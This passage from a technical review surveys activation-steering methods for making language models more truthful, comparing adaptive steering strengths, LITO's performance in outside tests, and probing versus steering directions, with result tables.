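Their remaining concern is interpretability. LITO users can inspect the five answers, their confidence scores and the classifier's ratings, but not the reasons for those ratings. A low rating might mean the classifier has detected a false claim, or only that the question resembles ones the model usually gets wrong.

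## Later ways to set the strength, and later tests of LITO

LITO finds a strength for each question by having the model write five full answers and comparing them. Several other methods calculate the strength from the model's activations as it writes, so they need only one answer or slightly more. For some of these methods, researchers also measured how much varying the strength contributes on its own, which helps show whether it is worth doing.

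### Strength set by a truth probe

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, proposed a method called ACT that uses ITI's probes during generation as well as before it. For each selected head, the probe reads the current activation x and returns a probability p(x) that the text is true. ACT then adds the head's steering vector multiplied by

α · (1 − p(x) + β)

where α and β are constants. The push is weakest when the probe rates the text as true, and grows as that rating falls. A positive β keeps some steering in place even when the probe is certain.

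ACT also uses several directions per head, because different errors, such as a superstition and a confusion between two people, may need different corrections. Wang and colleagues computed a separate truthful direction for each training question from TruthfulQA, clustered these directions, and trained new probes on each cluster. They tested the two changes separately on LLaMA-7B.

| LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA | True × Informative |
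|---|---|
| No steering | 23.1 |
| One direction, fixed strength | 27.6 |
| One direction, adaptive strength | 29.7 |
| Several directions, fixed strength | 40.4 |
| Several directions, adaptive strength (ACT) | 42.3 |

Among versions that steer along probe weights, adapting the strength adds about 2 points and using several directions adds nearly 13. ITI with a fixed strength scored 29.9 when it steered along the difference of means instead, so a better direction helped as much as an adaptive strength. ACT made the run only 2% longer, far less than writing five answers would. The size of its gain is less certain, because a fine-tuned language model did the grading. That model rated 58.0% of ACT's answers as true, but a panel of ten people rated only 47.9% as true. For the unsteered model, the two figures were close, at 24.0% and 23.4%.

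Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, let the probes decide whether to steer at all. After each token, their method, FASB, averages the selected probes' estimates that the text is false. Call this average d. The strength is

α · d if d is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

When d crosses the threshold, FASB deletes the last ten tokens, regenerates them with steering, and keeps steering for the rest of the answer. On Llama2-Chat-7B, FASB scored 80.6 on True × Informative, compared with 76.1 for ITI and 66.5 without steering.

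Without the deletion, the score was 62.1, worse than no steering, presumably because the model had already written the false claim by the time the probes detected it. Setting the strength from the question alone gave 72.6, worse than steering every answer equally. This somewhat supports LITO's decision to judge answers instead of predicting a strength from the question.

But Cheng and colleagues also tried one fixed strength on only the flagged answers, which scored 82.1, slightly better than the full method. So for written answers, the benefit came from leaving sound answers alone and rewriting the others, and adjusting the strength added nothing. The adaptive strength did help on the multiple-choice version of the benchmark, with 48.7% right against 43.0%. LITO can't leave an answer alone, since its weakest setting is α = 5.

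### The smallest push that should work

MERA replaces the fixed strength with a fixed target. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, trained a linear probe with weights w to predict the model's error, meaning one minus the probability it gives to the correct label. For an activation h, the predicted error is w · h. MERA looks for the shortest vector v that brings this prediction down to a threshold τ:

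v = 0 if w · h ≤ τ

v = −[(w · h − τ) / ‖w‖²] · w if w · h > τ

Moving an activation at right angles to w leaves its predicted error unchanged, so the shortest way to bring that error down to τ is to move straight along −w by a distance of (w · h − τ) / ‖w‖. With τ = 0.4, an activation with a predicted error of 0.7 moves three times as far as one with a predicted error of 0.5.

To choose τ, Hedström and colleagues tried ten values on labelled calibration examples and accepted the best only if it raised accuracy by more than a safety margin,

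√(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)

for K candidate thresholds, N examples and an accepted risk δ of being wrong. With their K = 10 and δ = 0.01, 500 examples would give a margin of 8.7 percentage points. If no threshold passes, MERA doesn't steer on that task.

Hedström and colleagues call this "abstention", but LITO abstains by giving the user no answer, whereas MERA gives the model's ordinary answer, right or wrong. A system could use both kinds, since MERA's protects against harmful steering but does nothing about a false answer the model would have given anyway, while LITO's withholds false answers but cannot restore a correct one that steering has made wrong.

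MERA's results depended heavily on the task. On six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, it removed up to 87% of the errors in recognising spam messages. On two sets of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, 19 of the 24 results showed no change, three showed gains and two showed tiny losses. Spam detection has only two possible labels, and a push may correct a model's tendency to overuse one of them. Truthful question answering is closer to answering exam questions, which requires facts that a push along one direction can't supply if the model lacks them.

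Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, took the opposite approach and applied the largest push that keeps the activation within the range typical of the desired behaviour. ITI has no such limit. Averaged over seven datasets, their method did better than MERA on five of six models. In their runs, MERA also sometimes did serious damage, and a small Qwen model lost 83% of its accuracy on one dataset. MERA's guarantee applies only to new questions from the same source as the calibration examples, and only if there are enough of those examples.

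### Learning the strength from examples

CLAS, by Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, does not use a truth score to set the strength. Each layer has a fixed steering direction d and a learned vector c, and CLAS changes the hidden state h to

h′ = h + (c · h + b) · d

where b is a learned constant. The number in brackets is the strength, which can differ for every token and layer and can even be negative. Hsu and colleagues learned c and b from ten prompts per task, each paired with a response that showed the desired behaviour, by raising the probability the model gave to those responses. On Llama-3.1-8B this took about three minutes, whereas searching for the best fixed strength took 65.

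CLAS provides the best evidence that varying the strength can matter a lot. On a truthful question-answering task built from MMLU, it averaged 79.5% over four models, compared with 58.5% for the best fixed strength along the same directions. Each model answered only 50 test questions, but the advantage also appeared on most of the other ten tasks. It was large for step-by-step arithmetic and negligible for making text more positive.

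However, CLAS does more than find the right dose of a known direction. One can rewrite its formula as

h′ = (I + d cᵀ) h + b · d

where I is the identity matrix. This is a small trained change to the layer, much like a light form of fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues also ran CLAS with random directions in place of meaningful ones. On Llama-3.1-8B it still averaged 63.1% over the eleven tasks, while a fixed strength along a random direction managed 24.7%. On the truthfulness task, random directions were competitive with the real ones. Much of what CLAS learns must therefore be in c, so its success says little about whether five strengths along a truthful direction would contain a correct answer.

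Not every adaptive rule helps, either. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) introduced DSAS, which multiplies a fixed strength by a probe's output, much as ACT does. In that paper's tests on reducing toxic text, DSAS usually preserved more of the model's general ability than MERA did for the same reduction. But Hsu and colleagues found that DSAS performed about as well as a fixed strength on their eleven tasks.

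### An outside test of LITO

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, ran LITO as a baseline for their own method, MAT-Steer, which steers for several qualities at once. For each quality t, such as truthfulness or lack of bias, MAT-Steer learns a direction θₜ and a gate gₜ that decides how strongly to apply it to each token:

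x′ = x + Σₜ gₜ(x) · θₜ, where gₜ(x) = sigmoid(wₜ · x + bₜ)

It then rescales x′ to the length of the original activation x. Training moves the activations of bad answers toward those of good ones and penalises gates that open on text that is already good. It also keeps the directions for different qualities nearly at right angles to one another, so that they interfere less.

The comparison used three multiple-choice benchmarks: TruthfulQA, Toxigen for toxicity and BBQ for social bias. NL-ITI in the table is a version of ITI with nonlinear probes.

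| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 |
| ITI | 52.68 | 52.55 | 53.45 |
| NL-ITI | 56.67 | 54.73 | 56.46 |
| LITO | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B. LITO beat every earlier steering method in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and lost to MAT-Steer in all nine. These results are useful support for LITO because they cover newer models and come from another group, which had no reason to favor it.

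LITO's lead over ITI is harder to interpret. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, it was 6.0 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 8.7 with the chat version. In LITO's original tests, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found ITI ahead by 0.3 points on TruthfulQA with Llama2. The two sets of scores measure different things, so the gaps aren't directly comparable. The choice of settings for ITI may also explain the difference. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues picked the best of five strengths for ITI after seeing the results, while Nguyen and colleagues kept the TruthfulQA settings from each steering baseline's original paper. Li and colleagues had chosen ITI's settings for a 2023 model, and those settings may suit Llama 3.1 badly.

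Nguyen and colleagues also do not explain how they adapted LITO to a multiple-choice test, or what they did when its classifier rejected all five candidates. Their TruthfulQA score is the share of probability that the model gives to the true options, which leaves no obvious place for "I have no comment". The simplest adaptation would use the classifier to pick one of the five strengths and then read off the option probabilities. If they did this, abstentions did not affect the score, and the 6-point lead is evidence that choosing a strength for each question helps, which LITO's own results could not show. If they did count abstentions, the lead might not be evidence of this.

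Nguyen and colleagues also trained every method on the combined training sets of the three benchmarks, while the original LITO had a separate classifier for each dataset. LITO's good results here suggest that it may not need separate classifiers, at least when the training data include examples of each kind of question.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the methods on HelpSteer, a dataset of prompts that call for longer responses. GPT-4 scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response with the higher average won. MAT-Steer won 55.8% of its comparisons with LITO, the closest baseline, and 71.6% of those with ITI. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had tested LITO only on phrases and sentences, so this result hints that it can also work on longer text. But Nguyen and colleagues report only win rates against MAT-Steer, which do not directly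 show how much LITO improved on the unsteered model.

### Directions for reading and directions for steering

LITO inherits its directions, and more recent work has examined which directions steer well. Li and colleagues had compared only two, the probe's weights and the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range between a probe-like direction and the difference of means, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their directions have the form

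w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is a matrix that records how widely examples of the same class spread in each direction. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which the spread is wide, which helps to separate true from false answers. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w points along Δμ.

Stronger steering nearly always has a bigger effect, so to compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker set the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's next-token predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering widened the gap between the model's score for the true answer and its score for the highest-scoring false one.

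The best direction for classification was never the best for steering. For truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best probe gave a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction widened the gap between true and false answers only 21–64% as much as steering along the difference of means. Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model showed that the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 cases.

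This makes it more important to know whether LITO steers along probe weights, as its preprint describes. If it does, raising α would not fully make up for the poor direction, because a larger α also increases the side effects. The evidence is indirect, since Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions by formula instead of training probes, and steered a whole layer instead of selected heads. They also give no reason to doubt LITO's classifier, which only reads hidden states, since reading them well does not require a good steering direction.

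### Which errors become abstentions

Sadeghi and Becker also examined what happens to different kinds of wrong answers. They gave the three models 4,000 short factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed "I don't know" as a reply. Each model gave its most probable answer and then five randomly sampled ones. If none of the six was correct, Sadeghi and Becker called the error uncertain when at most two samples repeated the first answer, and confident when at least four did.

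They then steered the models along an "unknown" direction. This is the difference between the average hidden state on questions where none of the six answers was correct and the average on questions where at least one was. The table shows how many percentage points the abstention rate rose in each group.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, random direction |
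|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +44 | +5 | +7 | +7 |
| Qwen | +30 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| Gemma | +18 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

Steering turned many uncertain errors into abstentions and lost few correct answers, but it barely affected confident errors. The direction matters, because steering in a random direction with the same side effect did much less.

The result points to a possible weakness in LITO. A confident error is likely to persist when the steering strength changes, so all five candidates may repeat it with high confidence scores. Comparing them would then not expose the error, and LITO's classifier would have to recognise it from the hidden states. It might do so, since it was trained on labelled mistakes, including confident ones. The published TA scores can't show whether it does, because they count a withheld guess and a withheld misconception equally. Sorting LITO's abstentions by how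 often the model repeats the same wrong answer would show whether LITO catches these errors.

Steering corrected few errors, even on questions where the model's main answer was wrong but at least one of its sampled answers was correct. Steering toward "unknown" corrected 11% of these questions in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models. Steering in a random direction corrected 6% in Llama, and 6% and 9% in the other two. These percentages are rough because there were only 71, 33 and 35 such questions. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that steering changed which of several nearly tied answers the model gave, and did not retrieve a fact.

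This is weak evidence against the idea that LITO can find correct answers at other strengths. Sadeghi and Becker steered toward "unknown", which should encourage a model to decline, and there is little reason to expect that to produce the right name or date. A truthful direction might do better, and they did not test LITO. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) is more relevant because it used directions meant to make answers correct. On 512 arithmetic reasoning problems, steering corrected some answers and made others wrong, and changing the strength did not make steering more reliable. LITO could still work, because it needs only one of its five candidates to be right, provided the classifier can identify it.
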